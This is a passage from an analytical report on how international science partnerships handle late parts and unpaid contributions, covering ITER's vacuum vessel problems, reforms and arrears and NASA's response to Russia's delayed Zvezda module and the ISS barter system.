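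Other changes corrected the design. By mid-2025, two suppliers had followed the ITER Organization's design to build prototypes of the pipes that will distribute cooling water behind the reactor's inner wall. The prototypes showed that the design needed significant changes, and Fusion for Energy had to postpone some of the contracts for the real pipes. If the pipes arrive late, the records may show a late European delivery, although the delay started with the ITER Organization's design. Fusion for Energy calls such change requests "a major problem" of previous years.

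Central management was at fault in other ways, according to its own head. Barabaschi reviewed the project after taking over in September 2022 and called for fewer layers of management, clearer responsibility and a culture in which staff could raise technical problems early. Although a new director has an obvious incentive to criticise the organisation he inherits, ITER had put a vessel sector with known defects into the pit only four months before his appointment, which supports his criticism.

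### Assembly by late 2026

Assembly has gone much better since the repairs. Module 7 went into the pit in April 2025, and module 6 went back in later that year. The third module to be installed, in November 2025, was the first to contain a European sector, according to the ITER Organization's *Sector module installation*. World Nuclear News reported that the sixth was installed on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule.

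Workers installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November. For the first time, they had to lower a module between two others, with about five centimetres to spare on each side. ITER expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report of its announcement. Workers will then weld the nine sectors into a closed ring at the joints whose dimensions had caused trouble.

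The six-month lead is measured against the 2024 baseline, which ITER drew up when the pit contained no modules. Under the 2016 baseline, the machine would have produced its first plasma by now. Still, ITER has installed seven modules in less than 20 months, whereas assembling module 6 alone once took 18 months.

### Was it free-riding?

Europe has paid far more than it expected to for the same share. South Korea took on two extra sectors, probably for payment, and still finished first. Governments trying to contribute as little as possible would be unlikely to act this way.

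The defects look more like the result of difficult work than of neglect. Sector 9 had serious welding faults at an Italian factory in 2025, after Europe had had years to learn from the Korean sectors. Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, acknowledged that Europe had built on South Korea's experience. Two suppliers with different governments and budgets both struggled to weld the same kind of object. ITER also knew about the faulty edges from 2020 and chose to continue, whereas a supplier that cut corners on purpose would need to hide the defects.

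The cooling pipes are the most plausible example of free-riding. A supplier earns the same credit for a cheap manufacturing process as for a careful one, as long as the part passes inspection. Cleaning and preparing metal before welding costs money, and slow corrosion may not show up until after delivery, so the credit system gives suppliers a reason to economise on that work. But the known facts fit an honest mistake equally well, and there is no evidence that anyone in South Korea decided to save money at the other members' expense.

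Some governments did hold back money. The United States and India fell behind on their contributions but had paid their arrears by mid-2023. The EU cut its agency's 2021–2027 budget by €1.05 billion, or 19%, with the reductions falling in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At least part of that cut may have been made because the stalled project had fewer bills to pay. These cases are closer to what economists call free-riding, but they don't explain misshapen vessel sectors or cracked pipes.

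## How did ITER respond to late parts and unpaid shares?

Barabaschi's 2022 call for fewer layers of management repeated advice that ITER had received in 2013. The advice came from an independent assessment of ITER's management, which the treaty requires every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment, and the New Yorker published its leaked summary. *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014) quotes the team's warning that the "project is in a malaise and could drift out of control."

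The team called ITER's leadership weak and told the council to start acting like a board of directors. It made 11 recommendations, including a quicker change of director-general and far fewer senior managers. Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research, also lists a realistic schedule, less bureaucracy and stronger systems engineering (making separately designed parts work together).

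Madia's team was particularly concerned about relations between the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies. It wrote that the central staff should see their own success as dependent on the agencies' success, but had not done so. The treaty had made conflict likely. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union makes the director-general responsible for the quality of components and for monitoring the timing of the work, while the agencies hold the money and sign the contracts. A director-general could therefore reject a bad part but could not pay a factory to work extra shifts.

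Europe and South Korea each had their own manufacturing techniques, mock-ups and tolerance margins for the vacuum vessel, and any change affected other components. According to *Pull together for fusion*, the resulting negotiations between the ITER Organization, the members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros.

An Indian team had made many of the same criticisms in 2011, with little effect. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council in 2014, told Physics Today that the council's attitude had since changed. It probably helped that Senator Dianne Feinstein, whose subcommittee funded the US energy department, was threatening to cut all $150 million requested for ITER in 2015. The council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, and applied them to the agencies and itself as well as the central staff, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Council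 approves actions to improve project management* (2014).

### The reforms from 2015

In March 2015 the council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Barabaschi became acting head of Europe's agency that month.

The plan let Bigot make technical decisions for the whole project, including ones the agencies had to follow. Before this, an agency that disliked a design decision could keep arguing with little consequence. Bigot also brought the heads of the agencies together in an Executive Project Board, where each had to explain delays to the others. The board still reviews the handling of major risks, according to ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). But the treaty stayed the same, so each agency still controlled its own spending and the director-general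 could not make it spend faster.

The Reserve Fund now pays for design changes that the ITER Organization requests. An agency that has to pay for a change ordered by someone else has good reason to resist it, or to stop work until the two sides agree on payment. The fund removes that reason and also gives the organization an incentive to avoid unnecessary changes. However, it cannot shorten the work that a change causes, such as the redesign of the cooling pipes in 2025.

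Joint project teams, in which engineers from the ITER Organization and the agencies worked on the same system, were meant to give suppliers less reason to hide problems and let the central staff hear of them sooner. The vessel had such a team, and ITER learned of the misshapen edges early, but managers were trying to keep to the old schedule and a defective sector was installed anyway.

The last change was to move some work from the members to the ITER Organization in return for cash. The organization, which has to keep the whole project running, then decides how much to spend on speed, and the member pays. It earned €39.4 million from construction work for the members' agencies in 2024 and €36.2 million in 2023. These sums are small compared with the €711 million it paid out of its regular budget in 2024, probably because a member that hands over work may also lose orders for its own companies.

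The most important case was the transfer of two vessel sectors from Europe to South Korea in 2016. The ITER Organization bought them under a direct contract, according to its annual report for 2024. The transfer relieved the overstretched European suppliers, and the second of the two sectors reached the site when Europe had delivered only one of its own five. But the first, which arrived in 2022, was one of the three Korean sectors that were out of tolerance. Buying it centrally did not prevent the defect, but it let the ITER Organization seek compensation under its own contract.

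### American and Indian arrears

ITER's treaty took effect in October 2007. That December, the US Congress cut nearly all of the country's ITER funding for fiscal 2008, causing the project's first big missed payment. The administration had asked for $160 million to cover hardware, staff, cash and a contingency. Congress provided $10.7 million for related research and nothing for the contribution itself. It also barred the energy department from making up the difference with other fusion money, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

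It is hard to say whether the US cut to ITER funding was due to free-riding or lack of money. Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* describes last-minute cuts to bring total spending down to the level President Bush demanded, which also led to hundreds of job losses at two American physics laboratories. But Congress gave the domestic fusion programme $278.5 million, about $10 million more than Bush had requested, according to Fusion Power Associates' *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007). Congress had less to spend on fusion than the administration wanted, and it protected the American laboratories by cutting the international project.

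In January 2008 Raymond Orbach, the energy department's under secretary for science, wrote to ITER's director-general that the United States was "firmly committed to meeting our obligations" (Fusion Power Associates, 2008), but he could not commit Congress. Congressional negotiators did not agree on $124 million until February 2009, and by then the American team had struggled for two years to keep a minimal staff, according to Fusion Power Associates' *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009). The timing limited the damage to the other members because site clearing had just begun in late 2007 and the design was still under review, so no one was waiting to install American parts.

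By 2014 the United States objected to ITER's management. GAO found that the energy department could not set a baseline for its own share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. Congress had provided $199 million for fiscal 2014, but the administration asked for only $150 million for 2015. At one meeting, an energy department official called the lower request appropriate while ITER had no baseline schedule, and the head of the American ITER office said it would delay the project further. Withholding money can push a badly run project to reform, but it also worsens the delays.

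The United States later fell behind on cash too, though it had paid its arrears by mid-2023. By the end of 2024 it had paid €581 million in cash, more than any other member except Europe. It had earned the least credit for parts, 110,427 units of account compared with China's 190,038, although the two countries owe equal shares overall. This gap does not prove a shortfall, because several American systems were still being designed and most of the credit for them comes later.

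India's shortfall was in cash rather than parts. By June 2021 it had delivered every element of the cryostat, the vacuum chamber that encloses the reactor, and all its components for the secondary cooling water system. Bigot nevertheless complained of "quite significant shortfalls" in cash that could soon delay ITER (Gulati, 2021, *Bigot reminds India of payment shortfalls for ITER reactor*). The ITER Organization needed that cash to assemble and install what the members had delivered.

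The Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of ITER Project* (2022), a written answer to India's parliament, gives the payments in crores of rupees (one crore is 10 million).

| Financial year | Grant to India's domestic agency (₹ crore) | Cash paid to ITER (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 430.6 | None |
| 2018–19 | 442.8 | 97.1 |
| 2019–20 | 624.5 | 46.5 |
| 2020–21 | 566.0 | 181.3 |
| 2021–22 | 620.0 | 245.1 |

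Over the five years, the cash came to about a fifth of the grants. India was plainly able to fund ITER, but it gave priority to the part of its contribution that employed Indian companies. When a member of parliament asked whether the country owed more than ₹1,000 crore, the minister neither confirmed nor denied it. He replied that all members pay according to ITER's demands and "individual Government considerations", which makes payment sound discretionary, although it is a treaty obligation.

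India had caught up by the end of 2024. It had paid €496 million, which was 9.3% of all the cash ITER had received and slightly above India's 9.1% share of construction costs. The comparison is rough because members need not split their shares between cash and parts in the same way.

### Remedies and exit under the treaty

ITER's treaty contains no fine or interest charge for a member that pays late, and no power to suspend or expel one. The council could amend ITER's financial regulations to add rules on contributions, but only unanimously, so the member in arrears would have to agree. Votes are supposed to reflect each member's contribution, which might allow the council to reduce a debtor's influence, but setting the voting system also requires unanimity.

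The council can reassign a late part to another member only with the consent of the members concerned. The transfer of the two vessel sectors in 2016 therefore needed Europe's agreement. A member that wanted to keep an order for its own industry could refuse, however late the part was.

If members disagree, either side can ask the chair of the council to mediate. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60, but can only recommend a solution. The dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

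There is no sign that ITER penalised the United States or India. Bigot publicly named India as behind on its payments, and the Indian government told parliament that members discuss one another's payments at council meetings (Department of Atomic Energy, *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, 2022). Peer pressure may have helped bring the money in, but it arrived several years late.

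The treaty is stricter about leaving. Members could not give notice of withdrawal until October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect, and Europe, as the host, cannot withdraw at all. Notice given in 2026 would take effect at the end of 2027. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to the cost of construction, and if it leaves once the machine is running, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it. The OECD's statement that members cannot leave during construction is therefore no longer true, though under the treaty leaving would save them little. But ITER would have to collect the debt from a government that had left, using the same weak procedures for settling disputes.

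The next large shortfall may come from Europe, ITER's host. Science|Business reported that EU auditors warned that Euratom may not be able to keep financing the much higher contributions the new baseline requires of Europe's agency. Europe pays nearly half of the construction cost, so the other six members could not easily cover a European shortfall.

### Russian deliveries since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained these rules. CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse, but ITER's members had no way to expel Russia, which was still building parts of their machine. One of those parts was PF1, a ring-shaped magnet coil for the top of the reactor. Russia shipped it from St Petersburg in November 2022, and in 2024 ITER was preparing to test it at low temperature.

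Russia kept delivering parts after that. In 2024 it sent 13 trucks of electrical switching equipment and two more with control desks and supports for the heating system. It also paid €24.8 million in cash, about as much as Japan. A notice from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, listed in IPR Library's *FYI* (2025), announced a further delivery of key equipment in November 2025. The number of Russians on ITER's staff rose from 68 at the end of 2021 to 93 at the end of 2024. In December 2026 the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute said Russians would take several ITER management posts, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

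Sanctions can obstruct such deliveries by blocking bank transfers, transport or the foreign components that a factory needs. Their effect on ITER is difficult to measure. Russia earned the least credit of any member in 2023 and 2024, at 4,459 units (about €9 million). But Japan, which is not under sanctions, earned only 5,677 units, so Russia's low figure may reflect the timing of milestones. The treaty does not require members to transfer equipment in breach of their own export controls, so sanctions could leave ITER without a part even though nobody had broken the treaty.

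Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian technology. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in December 2026 that the project would be impossible without Russia, which supplies components that nobody else makes (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026)). He was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg, where it would have been awkward to say otherwise. Still, Russia is responsible for all the vessel's upper ports and the entire switching network. Another country could probably learn to make them, but ITER would have to wait while it did.

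Russia has its own reasons to stay, including its right to all of the results. Sputnik cites reports that Russia's greatest gain from ITER was a domestic industry in superconducting materials. Both sides would lose if they broke off cooperation, and that probably did more than the treaty to keep the parts coming.

### Did the reforms work?

Bigot, who led ITER until his death in May 2022, spoke in a 2021 interview of "six years of sustained success in staying on schedule and budget" and said that nearly all of the major first-of-a-kind components had reached the site. The council had concluded in November 2017 that ITER "remains on track for success", according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Update* (2017).

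Critics can point to the further delay announced in 2024. Bigot had already admitted in the interview that first plasma might slip past 2025, a date he called the "best technically achievable". That description suggests the schedule left little or no room for problems. Seven members were making parts that nobody had made before, so such a schedule would probably have failed even under excellent management. By adopting it in 2016, the reformed ITER repeated a fault that Madia's team had criticised.

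The defects are weaker evidence against the reforms. South Korea ordered its first two vessel sectors five years before Bigot arrived, and some of the faults may date from early decisions about how to make the sectors. But the reformed organisation took delivery of faulty thermal shields and put a misshapen sector into the pit. Its inspections and judgement both failed, even though the director-general by then had the authority to stop the work.

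ITER's members had ordered many of the large parts years before they arrived, so the number of deliveries after 2015 is limited evidence that the reforms worked. Factories that started work around 2010 would have finished much of it by 2020 under any director-general. The clearest gains are in how the centre and the agencies make decisions and handle disputes, where the 2015 plan changed what each side stood to lose.

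ITER has performed better since 2024 by its own measures. ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports a schedule performance index above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025, meaning ITER completed slightly more work than planned. Credits for members' parts rose from about 40,000 units in 2023 to 107,000 in 2024, and Europe earned more than three-fifths of the 2024 total. By then Barabaschi had reorganised the central staff again and given project leaders more authority, so these results are better evidence about the second round of reforms and the later deadlines than about the first round.

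## What did NASA do when Russia could not pay for its space station module?

An unfinished reactor can wait for years, but an unfinished space station slowly sinks because of drag from the thin air at its altitude, and it needs engines to push it back up. On the ISS, these were to be provided by Zvezda, a service module that Russia had agreed to build and launch at its own expense. Zvezda would also control the station's flight and supply living quarters and life support while the partners assembled the rest, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1999). It was on the critical path because nobody could live on board permanently until it arrived. The first crew moved in less than four months after it docked.

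### Russia's missing money

Russia was supposed to launch the Zvezda module in April 1998. In late 1995 NASA began to doubt that Russia would fund the work steadily. The Russian government repeatedly said that it would solve the problem, despite growing evidence that it would not (GAO's *Space Station* (1997)). GAO warned Congress about the module in July 1996. That autumn Russia formally told NASA that Zvezda would be late for lack of funds, and in May 1997 NASA rearranged the station's assembly to allow for an eight-month delay.

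The Russian assurances probably delayed NASA's response by about a year. NASA had seen the risk in late 1995 but did not start work on a backup until early 1997.

Lack of money does seem to have caused most of the module's 27-month delay. NASA officials told GAO in 1997 that Russia had resumed its funding and that assembly of the module had restarted, but the money then ran short again and the launch date slipped further. In August 1999 NASA expected a launch that November, but Zvezda did not go up until 12 July 2000, according to *Una pertinaz fuga de aire deja prácticamente fuera de servicio* (Wicho, 2026), an article on a Spanish technology blog. The last few months of delay occurred because two Proton rockets, the type that was to carry Zvezda, failed in 1999 and Russia had to deal with the fault first.

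Zarya, the station's first module, also came from a Russian factory, but the United States owned it and paid for it under a contract. It reached orbit in November 1998, and a month later a shuttle crew joined it to the American module Unity. The contract let NASA's main contractor, Boeing, survey the work and watch tests on site. For the hardware that Russia funded itself, NASA had to rely on protocols and agreements between the two governments. NASA had also spent two years reviewing more than 265 Russian standards and documents and found the important ones acceptable.

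Zarya shows that Russian industry could deliver a working module when somebody paid for it, so manufacture abroad did not by itself cause Zvezda's delay. The comparison is imperfect because Zvezda had to perform more functions than Zarya. Zarya's launch date is also a poor measure of how punctual the factory was, because NASA held the module back to reduce the time it would spend waiting in orbit.

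### NASA's contingency plan

The plan that NASA drew up in 1997 had three steps, each meant for a worse case than the one before.

Step 1 protected the station if Zvezda was delayed by up to a year beyond the revised date. NASA postponed the modules that were due to fly before Zvezda, modified Zarya and began building the Interim Control Module, which could temporarily provide propulsion in Zvezda's place. It decided to finish this hardware even if Russia kept to the new schedule. NASA first estimated the cost of the Interim Control Module at $100 million, then at $113 million.

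Step 2 was for the possibility that Zvezda would be delayed further or never arrive. NASA would permanently replace the module's power, control and living quarters, partly by converting the American laboratory so that people could live in it. The first estimate was $750 million. Step 3 was for the possibility that Russia would no longer be a partner at all, so the others would have to take over supply flights, raising the station's orbit and crew rescue. NASA had no official estimate for this, but GAO expected the launches alone to cost billions of dollars over the station's ten-year life.

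By 1999 NASA had changed step 2. It was now more worried about whether Russia could afford the Progress cargo ships that were to raise the station's orbit and resupply it throughout its life. The new version gave the United States its own means of doing both and added payments to the Russian Space Agency. The amounts below are estimates that GAO reported in August 1999.

| Measure | Purpose | Cost ($ million) |
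|---|---|---|
| Interim Control Module and changes to Zarya | Hold the orbit if Zvezda was late again | 261 |
| American propulsion module | Raise the orbit permanently without Russia | 540 |
| Changes to the space shuttle | Let a docked shuttle raise the orbit | 90 |
| Logistics carriers | Bring dry cargo on the shuttle | 100 |
| Payment to Russia in 1998 | Near-term work on Zvezda, Progress and the Soyuz crew ships | 60 |
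| Payment to Russia planned for 1999 | Further goods and services | 100 |
| Total | | 1,151 |

The total matches NASA's overall estimate of about $1.2 billion for protection against Russia failing to meet its commitments. The figure was a forecast, and NASA did not need everything on the list. Zvezda arrived, and neither the Interim Control Module nor the propulsion module ever flew.

The $1.2 billion also does not include the cost of delays. When NASA brought Russia into the project in 1993, it expected to save $1.6 billion by finishing the station 15 months sooner, in June 2002. By September 1997 the planned completion date had slipped into 2003, and GAO concluded that most or all of the savings would disappear.

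NASA covered much of the early cost with money from its other programmes. In 1997 it moved $200 million to the station to cover the Russian delays, nearly all of it from the space shuttle. It later took $110 million from the station's own research budget and promised to return the money in future years. NASA admitted that this would affect the research, and early assessments suggested that some experiments would be delayed.

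The station had major financial problems besides Russia. NASA's estimate of the development cost rose from $17.4 billion to between $24 billion and $26 billion by 1999. The $1.2 billion makes up 14–18% of that increase. Boeing expected to overrun its contract by $986 million.

### What the payments bought

In return for the $60 million it paid in 1998, NASA received storage space in the Russian part of the station and 4,000 hours of crew time that the partners had allotted to Russia. The negotiators valued the time at about $11,000 an hour, based on the cost of research time on Mir, Russia's older space station. At that rate, the crew time was worth about $44 million, which leaves about $16 million for the storage.

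On paper, NASA bought something of equal value, but it may not have needed those hours yet. The station had no crew, and NASA was taking money from the budget for the experiments that would fill the time.

NASA tried to make sure the money was spent on Zvezda. In October 1998 its officials began checking that the Russian agency had placed orders with suppliers, and in November they began reviewing records of its payments to them. They found no sign of misuse, though GAO did not verify this itself. The checks could not stop Russia from spending its own money elsewhere, including on Mir, if NASA paid for work on Zvezda that Russia would otherwise have funded.

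This may be why NASA's administrator mentioned Mir when he told a House committee in February 1999 how NASA would decide on any further payments. NASA would first assess Zvezda's launch schedule, Russia's plans for Mir and the state of Russia's other hardware and rockets. NASA believed that Russia would find it extremely difficult to supply two stations at once. The two agencies listed things that NASA might buy with the planned $100 million, including a Soyuz to bring crews home, a virtual reality trainer and mock-ups of Russian hardware.

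### Did the plan give Russia the right incentives?

A backup weakens a late partner's bargaining position, because the others have little reason to pay more for that partner's component than a replacement would cost. The Interim Control Module only partly weakened Russia's position. It could keep the station in orbit, but nobody could live in it, so the partners still needed Zvezda before a permanent crew could move in. NASA first estimated that a full replacement would cost about $750 million, and it would also have taken time to build.

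Russia could therefore have held out for a lot of money. But the payments that NASA made or planned came to $160 million, and NASA was to get goods and services in return, so Russia doesn't seem to have exploited its position successfully. Russia also wanted to remain in the partnership, which would have limited what it could demand.

Backups also have the drawback of giving the partner somewhat less reason to hurry. Russia knew that NASA was going to finish the Interim Control Module in any case, so another delay would do less harm. This matters little, though, if the partner has no money.

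Paying Russia after it missed its date might also have led another partner to conclude that it would get cash if it was late. But the $60 million was small compared with the $991 million that NASA expected to spend on hardware to protect itself. If the factory lacked only money, paying for the work was much cheaper. NASA might have done better still by offering to buy crew time in 1996, when Russia first admitted the problem, although it would then have been paying before testing whether Russia could find the money itself.

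Russia would have had to pay any fine from the same budget that was failing to cover Zvezda. But Russia was also still supporting its own station, Mir, so although its shortage was real, it had some choice about what to cut. NASA's condition about Mir targeted that choice, and it made more sense than a fine because Russia could meet it by spending less.

NASA could, however, penalise Boeing, a contractor with money. For the six months to March 1997, it denied Boeing an award fee of nearly $34 million and took back the almost $10 million it had already paid towards that fee. Boeing reorganised and cut its staff on the project by 38%, but its forecast overrun rose from $600 million in 1997 to $986 million in March 1999. Even at a company that can pay them, fines do not quickly fix the problems that GAO blamed for the overruns: late drawings, late parts, rework and mistakes.

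NASA's need for Zvezda also made it harder to insist on quality. The partners had wanted the station to have at least an 81% chance of going ten years without being punctured by debris, then lowered the target to 76%. The station still missed it once NASA counted the Russian-funded hardware. Zvezda was loud enough to damage the crew's hearing unless engineers made it quieter.

NASA planned to waive the debris requirement for the launch and have better shielding fitted in orbit about three and a half years later. It estimated the chance of a puncture before then at less than 10% and argued that the module would provide capabilities that were otherwise unavailable. This was reasonable, but NASA might have been less willing to grant the waiver if a second set of living quarters had been ready.

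### The overall plan that came too late

NASA had prepared for Russia to fail, but it had no approved plan for the late delivery or loss of important hardware, whichever partner supplied it. GAO criticised this in 1999, when the first two modules were already in orbit. NASA had a draft plan but had not estimated the cost of every response in it.

The propulsion module showed why the missing cost figures mattered. NASA first relied on a contractor's quote, then arrived at a much higher cost after refining what the module had to do. In *Space Station*, GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Li (1999) said that a fully costed plan would have avoided some of this uncertainty. NASA's inspector general had made a similar criticism that March. NASA agreed that it needed cost estimates but wanted to keep them separate from the plan because they were sensitive. It had some reason for secrecy, since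 a partner that knows the cost of replacing its part knows roughly how much it can ask for.

GAO recommended that NASA finish the overall plan before Zvezda flew. NASA developed one, but the other partners had not fully approved it even after Zvezda was in orbit. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, though it noted that NASA could no longer comply with it as written. This suggests that partners find it easier to plan for one member's obvious trouble than to agree on what should happen if any of them fails, perhaps because a plan that covers any member's failure commits all of them.

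### NASA and its critics in Congress

Senator Dale Bumpers, a longtime opponent of the station, and Representative John Dingell requested GAO's 1997 report, which gave NASA's critics their strongest arguments. The station was supposed to cost no more than $2.1 billion a year and $17.4 billion through the end of assembly. GAO argued that NASA had advertised the savings from Russia's participation but wanted to exclude the extra funding from the limits when that participation began to cost money. GAO called the limits questionable as a way of controlling costs and suggested that Congress review the whole programme and decide what kind of station still merited support.

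NASA replied that it had set aside its financial reserves largely for uncertainty in American development work, not for Russian failures. It also said that a flat annual limit did not suit a development project, which normally needs more money in its middle years. It accepted GAO's recommendation to stop using the limits.

GAO was right about the accounting, because a spending limit has little effect if NASA can leave out unwelcome costs. But GAO was criticizing how NASA reported the cost of keeping Russia in the project, which does not show that NASA should have done without Russia. Step 3 of NASA's own plan would have cost billions. The critics' better argument was that NASA lost time while it accepted Russian assurances, and that starting the backup earlier would have given it more options.

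### Air leaks in Zvezda

The partners still depend on Zvezda, which has been in orbit for 26 years. Air leaks appeared in September 2019 in the PrK, a short tunnel between the module's living area and a docking port for Progress ships, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026). In October 2020 cosmonauts found and patched a crack about four centimetres long, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports. The patch slowed the leak but did not stop it, and the cause of the cracks is still unclear.

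In March 2026 a NASA official told Congress that the leaks had stopped. A month later the chair of NASA's advisory committee on the station said that its two main partners, the United States and Russia, still disagreed about how severe the leaks were and what their consequences might be. The two sides did agree to keep closing the hatch between their segments whenever the tunnel was open.

In the first week of June, the leak grew to two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA thought the method could put the structure at greater risk and told five of the seven people on board to shelter in a docked Dragon capsule. Roscosmos then called off the cutting, which NASA strongly supported. NASA could move people out of danger, but Roscosmos controlled repairs to the module it had contributed.

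Cosmonauts used a temporary repair instead, and in August NASA's Dana Weigel said there was "no ongoing leak" (SpacePolicyOnline, *SpaceX Replacing MRAPs with Cybertrucks Beginning with Crew-13*, 2026). But according to Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, the partners had decided by the autumn to keep the tunnel permanently closed. On 29 October the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied that anyone was mothballing it.

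The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bakanov's deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said that refuelling and orbit corrections were continuing and that the pressure inside the tunnel was 200–250 millimetres of mercury, about a quarter to a third of normal air pressure. The tunnel can therefore be closed to the crew while ships still dock at its far end.

The cargo ship Progress MS-36 followed this pattern in November. It docked on the 26th at another Russian module, Rassvet, where the crew can unload it (Wicho, 2026, *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera*). It may move to Zvezda's rear port later, but not before March 2027, when the ship now docked there is due to leave. Progress ships will have to keep making this second docking because the rear port is the best place for raising the station's orbit, since it lines up their engines with the station's main axis.

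## How did the space station's barter system handle hardware that was dropped?

Roscosmos could decide how to repair Zvezda because Russia owns the module. Each partner owns and controls the hardware it supplies, and pays to build and maintain it, under the station's 1998 Intergovernmental Agreement (*Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, Dutch Tractatenblad, 1998). Memoranda between NASA and the other space agencies add the details.

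Governments signed the agreement themselves instead of leaving it to their space agencies. One reason, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014), was that each party needed to commit billions of dollars over many years. But every partner's financial obligations depend on "the availability of appropriated funds", and each government promises only its best efforts to obtain the money. A government that runs into funding problems has to notify the others and consult them.

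Leaving the station partnership is also much easier than leaving ITER. A partner can withdraw with a year's notice and owes nothing towards the rest of construction. The exception is Canada, whose robotic arms are essential to the station. If Canada left, it would have to hand over whatever the United States needed to operate the arms, in return for compensation.

Partners settle disputes by consultation, and can go to mediation or arbitration only if they agree to. They also waive almost all claims against one another for damage, including indirect losses, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The waiver mainly protects them against lawsuits after accidents, but its wording is broad enough that a partner whose laboratory stood idle because another partner delivered a module late would probably have no claim.

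The agreement contains no fines, no interest on late contributions and no power to expel anyone. The nearest thing to a sanction is a clause in NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998). If a partner fails to operate its hardware or cover its share of running costs, the others meet to discuss what to do and might reduce its right to use the station. The clause does not cover a partner that never builds its hardware.

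### From hardware to research time

Partners earn the right to use the station by supplying parts of it. Europe and Japan each contributed a laboratory but not the solar panels or robotic arms that the laboratories depend on. They therefore gave up 49% of their laboratory space to the United States and Canada, in exchange for power, crew time and other services. The memorandum sets these shares:

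| Partner | American laboratory | European laboratory | Japanese laboratory | Power, crew time and running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | None | None | 51% | 12.8% |
| Europe | None | 51% | None | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Russia is not in the table because it keeps all of its own laboratory space and pays the share of running costs that its modules cause. The other four partners divide their running costs in the same proportions as power and crew time (the hours left after the astronauts have maintained the station), so a partner entitled to do more research also pays more.

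The shares also determine how often each partner's astronauts fly. With a crew of seven, Russia was to have three places and the other partners were to share four. Europe's 8.3% of those four places is about a third of a place, or one six-month stay every 18 months.

Partners may trade or sell any of these rights. They negotiate the terms of each deal separately, without a common unit like ITER's credits.

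### How Europe paid for the launch of Columbus

Europe's laboratory, Columbus, needed a launch on the American space shuttle. In October 1997 the European Space Agency (ESA) agreed to supply two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, along with freezers, refrigerators and technical support, in exchange for the launch. NASA would own the nodes and launch Columbus "at no charge", as ESA (1997) had announced that March. Alenia, an Italian company, would build the nodes. FlightGlobal reported that this would help Italy, which had received fewer ESA contracts than its payments entitled it to.

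*No Exchange of Funds* (Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, 1999) gives an ESA view of the advantages of barter, which fixed the cost of the launch in advance and let Europe spend the money on its own industry. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni estimate that all of ESA's station barters together brought European companies more than €300 million in extra work.

Barter did not guarantee the launch date. Under the memorandum, Columbus was due to launch in October 2002, but it did not launch until February 2008, largely because NASA grounded its shuttles after the accident that destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003. ESA had to keep the project going in the meantime, although it did not have to share the station's running costs until Columbus was working in orbit.

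NASA also changed its order. By ESA's account, the two agencies amended the deal in August 2000 because NASA wanted the nodes to perform functions it had planned for its own habitation module. In return, NASA took over buying the American equipment for Node 3. This did not fully cover ESA's extra costs, but ESA accepted the difference because it expected the American equipment to cost much more than NASA had estimated. ESA and the Italian space agency then had to increase the nodes' budget.

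A second amendment, in July 2002, covered further changes to the nodes. ESA had owed NASA nine refrigerator-freezers and a spare, but NASA now wanted only one test unit, and ESA's savings paid for much of the additional work on the nodes. The agencies also settled a debt over the cupola, a windowed dome. NASA had cut its order from two cupolas to one in 1999 but still provided services worth two cupolas, which left ESA in debt to NASA. NASA waived the debt and added some storage equipment and a credit towards astronaut training.

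The partners could therefore settle changes of this size without paying each other cash or going to court. It helped that both agencies still wanted the deal and each had something to offer the other. But without common prices, it is hard to tell whether Europe got full value for the additional work.

ESA has had to renegotiate how it pays its share of the station's running costs too. It planned to cover that share with nine flights of its cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, according to ESA's *International Space Station gets a boost from Europe*. It flew five, the last in 2014. In January 2013 the agencies extended the barter to include a service module for Orion, a new American spacecraft (ESA, *International partnership*, 2015). Europe thus covered part of its share of the station's costs with hardware for another project.

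By 2025 Europe had no cargo ship of its own. That October, ESA invited companies to deliver up to five tonnes to the station by 2028, and American firms were most likely to win the work. ESA cancelled the call in December. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments*, ESA announced in January 2026 that NASA would accept a smaller delivery combined with flights by new European vehicles that can also bring cargo back. The new deal keeps more of the money in Europe, but companies are still developing the vehicles and have until mid-2029 to demonstrate them.

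### Brazil's missing equipment

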